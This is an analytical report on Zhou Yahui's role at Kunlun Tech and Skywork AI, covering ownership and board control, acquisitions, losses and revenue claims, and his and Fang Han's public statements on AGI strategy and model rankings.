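# Zhou Yahui's leadership of Kunlun Tech and his public statements on AGI

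## Who is Zhou Yahui, and who runs Kunlun Tech?

Zhou Yahui (周亚辉, born in 1977) is a Chinese entrepreneur who founded the internet company Kunlun Tech in 2008. He remains its controlling shareholder and has been chief executive of its artificial-intelligence subsidiary, Skywork AI, since the fourth quarter of 2025. He stepped down as chairman of Kunlun Tech in April 2020, though the press often still calls him that. Fang Han (方汉), Kunlun Tech's chief executive, was also its chairman in August 2026.

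### The parent and its AI subsidiary

Kunlun Tech (昆仑万维, or Kunlun Wanwei) is based in Beijing and listed on ChiNext, the Shenzhen Stock Exchange's board for growth companies. It started out in web games. By 2025 its main businesses were AI products, the karaoke and live-streaming app StarMaker, the browser company Opera, and a portfolio of investments. In the summary of its 2025 annual report, Kunlun Tech (2026) reported revenue of 8.2 billion yuan, 45% more than in 2024, of which 7.7 billion came from outside China. Its official strategy is "All in AGI and AIGC". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at human level, and AIGC is AI-generated content. But Opera brought in $615 million, which is more than half of the group's revenue at about seven yuan to the dollar.

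Skywork AI is called Tiangong AI (天工) in Chinese, and Kunlun Tech uses both names for the subsidiary and for its AI products. Kunlun Tech controls Skywork AI Inc., which controls Beijing Tiangong Zhiying Technology, according to the resolutions of Kunlun Tech's board meeting of 25 June 2025 (*第五届董事会第二十九次会议决议公告*, 2025). At that meeting, the directors considered a plan for the Kunlun Fund, an investment partnership in which Kunlun Tech has a stake, to invest in Skywork AI Inc. The fund would first provide 200 million yuan as an interest-free convertible loan.

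The AI business develops models for video (SkyReels), music (Mureka), game worlds (Matrix-Game) and text and images (Skywork), and sells apps built around them. In July 2026 the company announced that the business had passed $800 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Over $700 million of that came from short-drama platforms, chiefly DramaWave, which streams serials made for phones. National Business Daily's *天工AI业务ARR突破8亿美元* (2026) reported the announcement in a promotional column, so the figures are the company's own. If they are roughly right, whoever runs Skywork AI is mostly running a streaming business that also develops AI models.

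### From founder to controlling shareholder

Zhou studied mechanical and then optical engineering at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He managed a small internet company from 2000 to 2004 and later developed new business at the social network RenRen. According to *James Yahui Zhou*, Opera's official biography of him, he was executive director and general manager of Kunlun Tech from March 2008, chairman from March 2011 to April 2020, and an ordinary director until May 2021. From July 2016 he was also chairman and chief executive of Opera, which a group of investors including Kunlun Tech had bought that year. When he resigned as chairman of Kunlun Tech, Wang Liwei replaced him and Zhou turned to OPay, an African payments company that had developed within Opera.

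So for at least four and a half years after May 2021, Zhou had no seat on the parent's board, though he kept his shares. At the end of 2025 he held 11.56% of Kunlun Tech in his own name. A limited partnership called Beijing Yingrui Century Software R&D Centre held another 15.11%. Kunlun Tech discloses that the two act in concert, so the rules treat them as one bloc, with a combined 26.67%. Li Qiong, Zhou's former wife, who received a large block of shares in their 2016 divorce, has 7.67%, and the company does not list her as part of the bloc. The next largest holder has 1.62%. Index funds and some 150,000 other shareholders hold smaller stakes, and all shares carry equal votes.

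A bloc of 27% would not control Kunlun Tech if all the other shareholders voted, but most of them don't. A shareholders' meeting on 24 December 2025 shows the effect. One motion allowed a subsidiary to draw on the company's bank credit line, with Kunlun Tech guaranteeing the debt. FilingReader's *Kunlun Tech shareholders approve subsidiary guarantees for 2026* (2025), a machine-written digest of the filing, reports that 91.8% of votes were in favour, on a turnout of 13.14% of the voting shares. Among small and medium investors, 67.1% of votes were against.

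The figures fit only if one large holder voted. Participants held 164,983,167 shares. If 145,126,025 of these were the shares in Zhou's own name, all voting yes, and the rest belonged to small investors who split as reported, the total is 91.8%, which matches the published figure to the last decimal. On that reading, Zhou would have cast about 88% of the votes, and all the other participants together would have held less than 2% of the company. He did not need Yingrui Century's larger stake to win. Higher turnout would make his position less secure, but opponents would still need more than 26.67% of all shares to outvote the bloc, and Li Qiong's support would give them less than a third of that.

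A shareholder in this position can steer a company without sitting on its board, because shareholders elect the directors. According to Kunlun Tech's 2024 annual report, *2024 年年度报告* (2025), the board controls overall strategy and appoints a chief executive for each line of business to carry it out. Directors who wanted to take the company in a direction Zhou opposed would have to expect him to vote against them at the next election.

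Chinese rules constrain Zhou mainly through disclosure and the approval of deals in which he has an interest. In June 2025 Kunlun Tech applied to Hang Seng Bank's Chinese arm for up to 200 million yuan of credit, and Zhou agreed to guarantee the debt personally, free of charge. The ChiNext listing rules class this as a related-party transaction, a deal between a company and someone with close ties to it. As Kunlun Tech reported in *第五届董事会第二十八次会议决议公告* (2025), the independent directors had to review the guarantee first, and the full board then approved it by seven votes to none, with no shareholder vote needed. A revision of China's Company Law that took effect in July 2024 added duties for founders in Zhou's position. A controlling shareholder who is not a director but in practice manages the company owes it a director's duties of loyalty and diligence. A controlling shareholder who instructs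 directors to harm the company shares their liability.

The guarantee was an easy case, since it cost the company nothing. The Kunlun Fund's planned investment in Skywork AI Inc. also went to the board as a related-party transaction. These safeguards seem to us to matter more in deals like this, because the price a related party pays for its stake in the subsidiary determines how much of the subsidiary is left for ordinary shareholders.

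Small investors have one further, limited protection. Kunlun Tech counts their votes separately, excluding directors, senior executives and anyone with 5% or more of the shares, according to its *2026 年第二次临时股东会决议公告* (2026), the results of its shareholders' meeting of 13 April 2026. The separate count shows the market what minority owners think, but the December motion passed even though two thirds of their votes opposed it.

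### The changes of late 2025

Zhou returned to day-to-day management of the AI business in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to the company's July 2026 announcement, which did not name the person he replaced. In October 2025 he had stepped down as chief executive of Opera to become its executive chairman, and Lin Song, previously co-chief executive, took over its management. Zhou thus moved from running the group's largest business by revenue to running the one at the centre of its AGI strategy. We have not seen him explain the timing, but the two changes look like parts of one decision.

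In a third change that quarter, Huang Guoqiang, a director of the parent, resigned for personal reasons on 19 December 2025, and the board nominated Zhou for a directorship. FilingReader's *Kunlun Tech announces board changes, secures 70m yuan credit facility* (2025) adds that Zhou's term would begin once shareholders approved the nomination at their first extraordinary meeting of 2026.

Zhou was very probably elected, so our best guess is that he has been a director of Kunlun Tech again since early 2026. The board had seven members before Huang left and seven again by April 2026, and Zhou could vote his own shares for himself. Opera's website lists only his earlier term as a director, which ended in May 2021, but that biography may be out of date. If he was elected, the description of him as an owner without a board seat fits only the period from May 2021 to the end of 2025.

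### Fang Han and the division of work

Fang Han became chief executive of Kunlun Tech in about May 2021, the month Zhou left the board. That date is estimated from *Kunlun Tech Management*, a page on the stock-data site Simply Wall St, which gave Fang's tenure as 4.5 years in late 2025. It fits with Kunlun Tech's *2020 年年度报告* (2021), the annual report published in late April that year, in which another executive, Jin Tian, signed as the person responsible for the company. It is less clear when Fang also became chairman, but he was chairing the board by 13 May 2025, according to Kunlun Tech's *第五届董事会第二十七次会议决议公告* (2025), the resolutions of that day's meeting.

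Fang is a manager who owns much less of the company than Zhou. He was not listed among the ten largest shareholders at the end of 2025, the smallest of whom held 0.54%. Simply Wall St puts his total pay at 1.3 million yuan.

He is responsible for the listed company itself. As its legal representative, he can bind it by signature under Chinese law, and he also signs its accounts and chairs its board. The board meeting of 17 April 2026 dealt with typical business. The directors agreed to let a subsidiary that designs AI chips, Aijie Kexin (艾捷科芯), raise 450 million yuan from outside investors and 100 million from its own managers. This cut the parent's stake from 58% to 48.6% and took the chip company out of its consolidated accounts (Kunlun Tech, *第五届董事会第四十次会议决议公告*, 2026). In August the company announced the sale of another subsidiary, Xianlai Entertainment, for 750 million yuan to concentrate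 on AI (Kunlun Tech, *Announcement on the Sale of Equity in Subsidiary Beijing Xianlai Entertainment*, 2026).

Zhou is chairman and chief executive of Skywork AI, but in practice his role is wider. He explained the group's AGI strategy for 2026 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, on 27 March 2026. Fang also spoke, as chairman and chief executive of the parent. Li Wenyao (2026), in *2026中关村论坛*, reported both men's titles that day, and they match the company's filings.

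A third speaker, Cheng Yu (成宇), presented the technical work behind the new video, music and game-world models. He is chief scientist of Kunlun Tech and a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The models belong to the Tiangong AI business, but his title is at the parent company, which suggests that the group does not strictly separate the two.

Formally, Zhou runs one line of business and answers for it to a board that Fang chairs, but Zhou's votes have a large influence on who sits on that board. We would describe Fang as running the listed company and Zhou as setting its direction. We base this on their formal powers and public appearances, which don't show how the two men settle disagreements.

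### Why some reports call Zhou the chairman

On 6 July 2026 the news portal Sina republished an article from a telecoms and finance site about Kunlun Tech's losses, *昆仑万维两年多共亏损超40亿元 董事长周亚辉表示“亏得心甘情愿”* (Zhao Xinyu, 2026). The headline refers to "chairman Zhou Yahui", but the text describes him as the founder of Kunlun Tech and the chairman and chief executive of its subsidiary Tiangong AI. The headline writer seems to have attributed his chairmanship of the subsidiary to the parent company.

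The headline is wrong. Fang had chaired a meeting of the parent's board on 1 July, five days earlier, according to Kunlun Tech's *第五届董事会第四十五次会议决议公告* (2026). The company then replaced its fifth board with a sixth but did not bring Zhou back as chairman. Fang chaired the new board's second meeting on 10 August, according to Kunlun Tech's *Announcement on Resolutions of the Second Meeting of the Sixth Board* (2026).

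At that August meeting, the directors also approved a plan to issue new shares and list them in Hong Kong, subject to a shareholder vote and regulators' consent. Unless Zhou and Yingrui Century bought some of the new shares, the listing would reduce their 26.67%.

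## How did a games company come to bet on large models, and what has it cost?

Kunlun Tech had changed its main business several times before it turned to AI. It moved from web games to mobile games in 2012. After listing in 2015, it bought stakes in Opera, the card-game company Xianlai Entertainment (Xianlai Huyu) and StarMaker. Games fell from about a third of revenue in 2021 to 4.3% in 2025. This history comes from *昆仑万维用AI“以旧换新”* (2026), a critical TMTPost article by the contributor Yinxing Keji. The article dates the company's "All in AGI and AIGC" strategy to the end of 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

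Investors backed Kunlun Tech's AI strategy before it had produced any revenue. In February 2023 the company told investors that it had launched an AI music model in mid-2022 and had partners in music and education. Its share price rose so fast between 22 and 24 March that exchange rules required a notice, in which the company stated that neither it nor its controlling shareholder was planning any major undisclosed transaction, and that Zhou had not traded during those days. On 13 April, in reply to an inquiry from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange, the company said that its AI products had not yet contributed to revenue. Li Panpan pointed out the discrepancy with the February statement in *Yicai Global*.

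### The purchase of Singularity AI

The company developed its first large language model, Tiangong 3.5, with a start-up called Singularity AI (奇点智源), and public testing began on 17 April 2023. Singularity AI had worked in the field for longer. It started work on a Chinese version of OpenAI's GPT-3 in October 2020 and finished training a 14-billion-parameter model in March 2021, according to Notrice (2023), in *Kunlun Tech's Subsidiary to Acquire the Entire Equity of Singularity AI*. But it had very little business. It lost 10.9 million yuan on revenue of 4.2 million in 2022, and 23.7 million on revenue of 2.1 million in the first quarter of 2023 alone, Tang (2023) reported in *Kunlun Tech to Spend USD560 Million to Acquire, Increase Capital of LLM*.

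On 14 June 2023 Kunlun Tech announced that it would buy all of Singularity AI for US$160 million, about 260 times the start-up's 2022 revenue. Star Group Interactive, the Kunlun subsidiary that runs StarMaker, would make the purchase and pay in new shares of its own. Another subsidiary, wholly owned by Kunlun Tech, would then put US$400 million into Star Group.

Press accounts of the resulting stakes conflict. Zhao Yangge, in *Kunlun Tech to take over AI firm Singularity*, wrote that Kunlun Tech would obtain 25% of Singularity AI. Notrice had the 25% going the other way, to Singularity AI's owners as a stake in Star Group, while Tang gave those owners 15.4%. The valuation filed with the deal, Zhongtianhua's *Star Group Interactive Inc.股东拟进行股权置换所涉及Star Group Interactive Inc.股东全部权益价值资产评估报告* (2023), makes it possible to work out the answer. It put Star Group's value at US$480 million and listed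 the existing owners. Adding US$160 million of new shares and then US$400 million of new capital gives these stakes in Star Group:

| Owner | Before the deal | After the share issue | After the capital increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunlun Tech's subsidiaries | 80% | 60% | 75.4% |
| Happy Entertainment, a minority owner | 20% | 15% | 9.2% |
| Former owners of Singularity AI | 0% | 25% | 15.4% |

So Notrice and Tang were both right, about different stages, and Zhao Yangge had the transaction backwards.

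The US$560 million in Tang's headline combines a payment made in shares with money that would move from one Kunlun company to another. The share payment required no cash, but it reduced Kunlun Tech's claim on StarMaker's profits. The transfer would become a cost to the group only as Star Group spent the money.

Whether the price was fair is harder to judge. Zhongtianhua valued only Star Group, a profitable business that earned 239 million yuan in 2022, and relied largely on Star Group's own forecasts. The two sides negotiated the price of Singularity AI. If it was worth much less than US$160 million, Star Group's existing owners, chiefly Kunlun Tech, bore most of the difference. What they got was a team that had already trained a large model, at a time when few Chinese companies had one. (Star Group had also bought the web address chatgpt.cn, for 5.68 million yuan.)

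The identity of the sellers matters for the same reason. Tang mentions two shareholders without naming them, and their names don't appear in the valuation either, so it is unclear whether Zhou had an interest in Singularity AI, which would have made the purchase a related-party transaction. These accounts also contain no comment on the deal from the independent directors or the exchange. The exchange's April inquiry came two months earlier and concerned AI revenue.

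By the day after the announcement, Kunlun Tech's share price had risen 286% since the start of 2023. A week later it fell 20% in a day, to 50.34 yuan, when Zhou's former wife, Li Qiong, disclosed a plan to sell up to 3% of the company (Liao (2023), in *China's Kunlun Tech Tanks as Billionaire Divorcee Plots Selling up to 3%*). By 21 September it was about 30.6 yuan.

Income from the models started small. In July 2023 Beijing Milaiwu, which operates the live-streaming app Inke, agreed to pay up to 15 million yuan for one year of text and image generation, according to Kunlun Tech's *关于公司与 B 端客户签订 AI 技术服务协议的公告* (2023). The maximum was about 0.3% of the group's revenue that year. Kunlun Tech already knew the customer, having made a good profit on an earlier investment in Inke.

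Kunlun Tech's *2023 年半年度报告* (2023), published that August, warned shareholders near the front that spending on AGI and AIGC could lead to losses if it did not pay off in time. The company's *2023 年年度报告* (2024) repeated the warning the following April. The company made a profit in 2023 but reported a loss of 187 million yuan for the first quarter of 2024.

### Chips, new capital and a disposal

In September 2023 Kunlun Tech took control of the chip start-up Aijie Kexin by investing 680 million yuan of new capital in it for a 58% stake. The company's stated aim was to own the whole chain from computing power through models to applications, and it said the deal was not a related-party transaction and did not need a board vote (Kunlun Tech's *关于公司投资并控股 AI 大算力芯片创业企业艾捷科芯的公告* (2023)). Xu (2023), in *China's Kunlun Tech to Buy 58% Stake in AI Startup Aijie Kexin*, gave the purpose as a stable supply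 of computing power.

Aijie Kexin does not seem to have supplied any chips yet. In April 2026 Kunlun Tech was still describing design and verification work as on schedule. The start-up's implied value has nonetheless risen, from about 1.2 billion yuan at the 2023 purchase to 4.05 billion in the April 2026 fundraising, in which outside investors took 11.1%. At that price Kunlun Tech's remaining 48.6% is worth nearly 2 billion yuan, almost three times what it put in, though it has not sold any of its stake.

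Outside money has played a much smaller part at Skywork AI. Its first formal funding round, in August 2025, raised 500 million yuan. Kunlun Group Limited, a wholly owned subsidiary of Kunlun Tech, invested 200 million, and the Kunlun Fund contributed another 200 million by converting its interest-free loan of that June into shares. The last 100 million came from a company that FilingReader's *Kunlun Tech invests 500m yuan in AI subsidiary* (2025) calls Beijing Miliary Network Technology, which is probably another transliteration of Beijing Milaiwu, the customer of 2023. At least four fifths of the round therefore came from Kunlun Tech or a fund in which it has a stake, which makes it weak evidence of what an independent investor would pay for Skywork AI.

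The company's filings clearly confirm only one related-party loan to the AI business, which came from the Kunlun Fund. The independent directors approved it at a special meeting, and the full board then approved it by seven votes to none. Zhou's personal guarantee of June 2025 covered bank credit for the parent company, and the filing describes no loan from him to Skywork AI.

Kunlun Tech has also raised money by selling its 99% stake in Xianlai Entertainment. In August 2026, a company owned by Xianlai's chairman, Xiong Liang, agreed to buy the stake for 750 million yuan, with half due by 30 September 2026 and the rest in three annual instalments. According to InvestGame's *Kunlun Wanwei is selling Xianlai Huyu for $111m* (2026), the price was about 80% below what Kunlun Tech had paid for the business between 2016 and 2019, and Xianlai's annual profit had fallen from $174 million in 2018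 to $10 million in 2025.

### What the accounts show

The table gives the group's results in billions of yuan. Research spending covers every business, including Opera, so it overstates what the company spent on models. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Period | Revenue | Research | Net profit or loss | Operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.74 | – | 1.15 | 0.83 |
| 2023 | 4.92 | 0.97 | 1.26 | 0.88 |
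| 2024 | 5.66 | 1.54 | −1.59 | 0.29 |
| 2025 | 8.20 | 1.6 | −1.59 | −0.74 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.57 | – | −0.89 | – |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.79 | – | 1.98 | – |

Most of the annual figures come from the company's annual reports. The 2023 research figure is calculated from the 59.5% increase Kunlun Tech reported for 2024, and the 2025 figure is a round number from a commentator Zhao Xinyu quoted. The figure for the second quarter of 2026 is the half-year result in Quartr's *Kunlun Tech Co (300418) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) minus the first-quarter result.

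Investment losses, rather than spending on AI, account for roughly half of the group's 2024 loss, ignoring tax and minority interests. The group went from a profit of 1.26 billion yuan in 2023 to a loss of 1.59 billion in 2024, a swing of 2.85 billion, while research spending rose by only about 570 million. Investments lost 820 million in 2024, mostly because shares the group held fell in value, whereas in 2023 it had booked gains of about 670 million on financial assets.

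The 2025 loss was almost the same size, but operating cash flow, which leaves out changes in the value of investments, went from an inflow of 290 million yuan to an outflow of 736 million. Research spending hardly grew, so marketing is the more likely cause. TMTPost puts selling costs in 2025 at 4.18 billion yuan, 51% of revenue and more than two and a half times the research budget. Much of this presumably went on advertising the short-drama apps, although the figure covers the whole group.

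Net profit can move in the opposite direction to the underlying business. In the third quarter of 2025, the group reported a profit of 190 million yuan while its operations used 174 million yuan in cash.

The profit for the second quarter of 2026 also needs caution. Quartr does not give its cause, but the most likely one is that Kunlun Tech gave up control of Aijie Kexin. When a company gives up control of a subsidiary, Chinese accounting rules require it to revalue the stake it keeps and book the difference from the old book value as profit. Kunlun Tech's stake was worth 1.97 billion yuan at the April price, and its profit for the quarter was 1.98 billion. The two figures are close partly by chance, since the gain excludes the stake's old book value and the profit includes the group's other results, but the match still makes a sudden turnaround in the AI business an unlikely explanation.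 The consolidated accounts also no longer include Aijie Kexin's research costs, so spending before and after April 2026 will be hard to compare.

### "Willingly" losing money

Zhou's best-known comment on the losses is that he had to lose at least 100 million yuan every month, "but willingly". Zhao Xinyu quoted it in a July 2026 article, when Zhou was chairman and chief executive of Skywork AI. Zhao wrote that Zhou had said it publicly before, but did not give the date or occasion. Zhao presented the quote alongside the group's losses, which averaged about 133 million yuan a month in 2024 and 2025.

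Zhou's remark is less precise than that comparison suggests, because the group's losses include investment losses and he may have meant only the AI business. If he meant the group's losses, he and Beijing Yingrui Century, which together held 26.67% of the shares, bore just over a quarter of them, and other shareholders bore the rest. According to the same article, he conceded that going all in on AI might fail but said that a company that did not do so would certainly fall behind.

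### The $800 million claim

On 2 July 2026, Kunlun Tech announced ARR of over $800 million, with over $700 million from short-drama platforms and over $100 million from AI tools (Yicai's *昆仑万维：天工AI业务ARR突破8亿美元* (2026)). In earlier reports, the company calculated ARR by multiplying one month's gross receipts by twelve. If it used the same method here, gross receipts in the latest month were about $67 million, with $58 million from dramas and $8 million from tools.

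Gross receipts are what customers pay, and they can exceed the revenue a company books, for instance when it spreads a subscription over several months. "Recurring" also overstates how regular this income is, because DramaWave earns money from advertising and one-off purchases, such as payments to finish a single serial, as well as from subscriptions.

The growth appears to be real. Short-drama receipts rose from about $10 million a month in March 2025 to nearly $36 million in December. That gave an ARR of over $400 million, but reported short-drama revenue for all of 2025 was 1.62 billion yuan, or about $230 million. Most of that gap is to be expected when a fast-growing business annualises its best month. At August 2026 exchange rates, $67 million a month is about 1.35 billion yuan a quarter, close to half of the group's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. That is plausible if the business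 reached this level only towards the end of the quarter.

ARR also leaves out costs. TMTPost gives a gross margin of 79% for AI short dramas, but gross margin excludes marketing. The ARR claim implies revenue of roughly 450 million yuan a month, while the group's selling costs averaged about 350 million yuan a month in 2025. Some of those costs belong to Opera and StarMaker, and 2026 spending may differ. Still, a business could reach $800 million in ARR and lose money if it has to keep paying to attract an audience.

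Very little of this income comes from selling access to models directly. TMTPost reports 65 million yuan from this source in the first half of 2025, less than 2% of group revenue. The AI tools business is broader, but it makes up only about an eighth of the claimed ARR. The whole AI segment brought in 2.37 billion yuan in 2025, about 68% of it from short dramas.

The dramas can arguably be counted as AI income because AI generated more than 80% of newly released content on DramaWave, according to the July announcement. If that makes production much cheaper, the models are contributing to profit even though nobody pays for them separately. But the figure doesn't measure viewing or revenue, and older dramas with human actors may still earn a good deal. Kunlun Tech's production tool, SkyProduction, also uses ByteDance's Seedance and Kuaishou's Kling as well as its own models. The dramas are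 therefore better evidence that the company can sell AI-made entertainment than that its models are a business in themselves.

### The charge of following fashions

TMTPost's article argues that Kunlun Tech has joined nearly every market craze, including the metaverse, new energy and AI, and that it may one day drop AI as it dropped card games. It describes the company as a middleman that buys computing from model developers and audiences from Meta and Google, and earns the difference. It also suggests that the sale of Xianlai and the planned Hong Kong listing serve the same purpose. Hong Kong investors have valued loss-making AI companies at high multiples of revenue, so a company with fewer unrelated businesses might get a higher valuation.

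The company's own reports lend the charge some support. Kunlun Tech's annual report for 2024 described Opera as an information and metaverse platform, and a year later the company was calling it an AI agent browser platform. Opera had added AI features by then, including a browser that carries out tasks for the user, but it still made its money from advertising and search. Another weak point is the Tiangong assistant, which the company said peaked at more than 10 million monthly users in 2024. TMTPost cites an outside ranking that put the app at 3.06 million in June 2026, against about 130 million for DeepSeek. The two counts may use different methods, but that probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

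In its 2024 annual report, Kunlun Tech attributed its losses to deliberate investment and market swings, and said its core business was sound. It called AI a rare opportunity that it would pursue despite short-term losses. It expected both the industry as a whole and its own AI model business to invest heavily in 2023 and 2024, grow at a loss in 2025 and 2026, and start making money in 2027. Zhou has since given a looser timetable. TMTPost quotes him as saying that the company could be profitable in 2027 or 2028 if it wanted to be, and would definitely be profitable after that.

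The charge fits the events of early 2023 better than what followed. A company interested only in its share price could have cut research spending once the price fell and losses began, but Kunlun Tech kept it at around 1.5 billion yuan a year. Its aims in AI have changed, however. It began with a general chatbot and a plan to make its own chips, and by 2026 most of its AI income came from serials for phones.

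## What have Zhou and Fang Han said about AGI and about US laboratories?

Kunlun Tech made its first major claims about AI in unsigned company statements. In a reply to investors, reported by the technology news site DoNews on 25 February 2023, the company promised a Chinese product like ChatGPT within the year, developed with Singularity AI. In April the company said that their joint model, Tiangong 3.5, was the first Chinese large language model to achieve real "emergence". Fang was chief executive at the time, and Zhou was not on Kunlun Tech's board.

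The company met its deadline easily, since testing began that same month. Its claim of emergence is harder to believe. Emergent abilities, such as arithmetic in several steps, appear only once a model passes a certain size. To demonstrate them, a developer would give the same tasks to smaller and larger versions of a model and show a jump in the results. DoNews reported no such comparison, though it did report that the model had on the order of a hundred billion parameters, about seven times as many as Singularity AI's 2021 model. A model that large may well have had emergent abilities, but its Chinese rivals may have too, including Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, which had opened to testers in March.

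### The strategy of March 2026

Zhou, as chairman and chief executive of Skywork AI, presented the group's AGI strategy at the Zhongguancun Forum on 27 March 2026. Li Wenyao reported that Zhou called it a "3+1" structure. Four weeks later, in the summary of its 2025 annual report, Kunlun Tech called the strategy announced at the forum "4+3".

The labels "3+1" and "4+3" describe the same plan. "3+1" refers to three content platforms and one agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks using tools such as a browser. "4+3" refers to the four underlying models and the three platforms. It omits the agent, although the company still describes the agent at length in the same document.

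| Layer | Parts |
|---|---|
| Four base models | SkyReels (video), Mureka (music), Matrix-Game (game worlds), Skywork (text and images) |
| Three platforms | Short dramas, music, games |
| One agent | Skywork Super Agents |

Zhou argued that the platforms would let the company combine its models with the production and distribution of content. It would make dramas with its own tools and show them on its own app, earning money from an audience instead of from selling access to a model. The company wants DramaWave to become an AI version of Netflix and Mureka an AI version of Spotify. The games platform is the least developed, and its main title, a school-life simulation with AI characters, was still in testing in April 2026. According to TMTPost, Zhou also told the forum that 2028 would be the year of the "platform economy".

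The agent produces slides, spreadsheets, websites and video for office and creative work. Since an update in June 2026, it can divide a large job among dozens of sub-agents or more than a hundred, some of which check the others' work. According to company figures reported by Securities Times in *昆仑万维天工3.1正式发布* (2026), heavy users go through more than 40 rounds of revision per project, and the agent's revenue tripled within a month of the previous version's release. The company did not give the starting amount.

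Fang spoke at the same forum in his role as chairman and chief executive of Kunlun Tech. He said that models covering every medium would make content cheaper and easier to create, and that one billion creators might one day use AI to make content for seven billion people. That would make about one person in eight worldwide a creator. He gave no date, and the forecast is more about the size of a market than the abilities of AI.

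### What "AGI" means in the plan

Neither man said in these statements how to judge whether the company had reached AGI. The closest thing to an official definition is an unsigned passage in the 2025 annual report summary, where Kunlun Tech wrote that AGI is no longer a philosophical question but an economic one, and that rising productivity among people and organisations has brought the goal closer. The passage does not specify how much productivity would count, or in what kinds of work.

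A more definite version exists only second-hand. *Why Chatbots Capture Only 10% of the AI Market*, an undated ShiZhen AI blog post about the forum, defines AGI as the ability to automate digital and physical workflows. By this definition, AGI already exists in some fields. According to the post, Zhou argues that this makes AGI an engineering problem whose progress a company can measure.

The post is probably a fair account of Zhou's general argument, since its profit dates match those that TMTPost attributes to him and the contrast with philosophy matches the annual report. But it is not a reliable source for his exact words. It describes a recent Kimi model as having 2.5 billion parameters, apparently a misreading of the name Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion.

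The post also makes it more likely that Zhou's remark about losing at least 100 million yuan a month referred only to the AI business. The post lists losses of 1.2 to 1.5 billion yuan in each of the past three years, but the group as a whole made a profit in 2023.

Kunlun Tech's plan is almost automatically an AGI strategy under the workflow definition, because a system that turns a script into a finished drama automates a workflow. AGI usually means a system with a broad range of abilities, so a video model that could not do accounts or debug software would not qualify, however good its films were. The workflow definition also makes it unnecessary to give a date for AGI. Zhou has instead given dates for profits, platforms and, according to ShiZhen AI, a game-world model as advanced in its field as GPT-4 was in text, which he thought might not appear until 2028.

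Two parts of the plan do relate to general intelligence in the usual sense. The first is the text model and the agent, which both have to handle many kinds of work. The second is the world model, which generates an environment and updates it as a user acts. In principle, robots and other agents could practise in such environments far more cheaply than in real ones.

Fang made this argument at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 19 July 2026, where he launched Matrix-Game 3.5. In a press release, *The First Year of World Models* (2026), Kunlun Tech reported that he had "formally declared" 2026 to be that year. According to TMTPost, he predicted that world models would supply unlimited training data for robots and become basic infrastructure for the games industry within three to five years. He also expected them to be a creative tool for the general public.

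TMTPost's contributor doubted all three predictions, arguing that an AI trained in a simulated world may fail in the real one, that game rules are complex and hard to enforce in real time, and that generating worlds may cost more than ordinary creators can pay. The first objection matters most for AGI. A generated world can look right and still get the physics wrong, and a robot trained in it would learn the errors. To support his case, Fang needs evidence that skills learned in Matrix-Game carry over to real machines, which the speed and resolution figures released at launch don't provide.

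### Chatbots, agents and going "all in"

ShiZhen AI also reports that Zhou thinks chatbots make up only a tenth of the largest market, and that the real opportunity is in agents for businesses. He expected agents to displace workplace software such as Alibaba's DingTalk and ByteDance's Feishu, and to let one person run a company without finance or sales staff. He also expected prices to rise for specialised models, such as those for programmers, and to fall for general ones. There seems to be no transcript or recording to confirm the one-tenth figure, and the post does not include his basis for it.

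The general view was common in China by then. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reports that several AI executives at a Tsinghua University summit on 10 January 2026 warned that the chatbot boom was nearing its limits and called for a move to autonomous agents. The view also suited Zhou, whose own chatbot had lost most of its users.

The view that agents for businesses are the main opportunity fits less well with his company's business, since all three platforms in the plan are for entertainment and short dramas bring in most of the AI income. The dramas may pay for the development of agents, but Zhou does not make that argument in the statements quoted here.

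His best-documented statement is in the company's announcement of 2 July 2026, carried by National Business Daily. He said that AI was moving "from models to revenue" and would redefine every internet platform, content industry and software product. He also warned that companies that did not go all in on AI would fall behind.

This is a good argument for using AI but a weaker one for training models. A studio could make all its dramas with ByteDance's video model and have no research budget. Kunlun Tech's production tool already uses rivals' models alongside its own. To justify spending on research, Zhou would need to show that the company can make better or cheaper content with its own model than with a rented one.

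### How strong are the claims of world rank?

Kunlun Tech's strongest claims to world leadership are in video and music. The table lists the main ones, taken from the annual report summary.

| Model | The company's claim | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| SkyReels V4 | First at its release in February 2026 for video with sound, made from text or from an image | Artificial Analysis: which of two clips people prefer when they don't know which model made them |
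| Mureka V8 | First for both vocals and instrumentals | Artificial Analysis: the same kind of comparison, for music |
| Mureka V9 | No rank | – |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | Level with Google's Genie 3 | No named test |
| Skywork reward models | First on RewardBench for a long period | Whether a model that grades answers picks the better one |
| Skywork Deep Research agent | A record on BrowseComp in August 2025 | Finding obscure facts on the web |

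Artificial Analysis is an independent firm, and its voters don't know whose work they are judging, so a company's reputation should not affect the result. But its rankings measure preferences between short samples, not whether a model can keep a character's face consistent through a whole serial, which matters more to DramaWave.

Rankings also go out of date quickly. The rivals that Kunlun Tech named for SkyReels V4, including Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2, were the leading models of early 2026. ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July, and Kunlun Tech added it to its own drama tool within days, according to TMTPost. The company evidently thought its customers would want a rival's newer model. The claim that SkyReels V4 ranked first in February is plausible, but it is not evidence that the model still led at the end of the year.

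The first places the company claimed in music belong to Mureka V8, but the model it launched at the March forum was V9. In its annual report summary, the company described V9 as better at following lyrics and the user's intentions, but gave no new rank.

The claim for Matrix-Game is the weakest of the three. In the July announcement, the company said that Matrix-Game too had topped an authoritative international leaderboard, but did not name the leaderboard. TMTPost judged that even the later Matrix-Game 3.5 performed well below Genie 3, and that its advantage was being cheap and easy to run. Version 3.5 generates 20 frames a second on a single chip and keeps about a minute of play in memory. TMTPost did not cite a head-to-head test either, but its judgement is hard to reconcile with the company's claim in April that the older version already matched Genie 3.

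Kunlun Tech is not among the leaders in text, which matters most for general intelligence. TMTPost reported that the company's Tiangong model was outside the top ten in the August 2026 edition of SuperCLUE, a Chinese-language test of general models. Kunlun Tech's better results are in narrower areas or against older rivals. In November 2025, for example, it announced that Skywork R1V4 had beaten Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on five of eight tests of understanding images. Google released Gemini 3 that same month.

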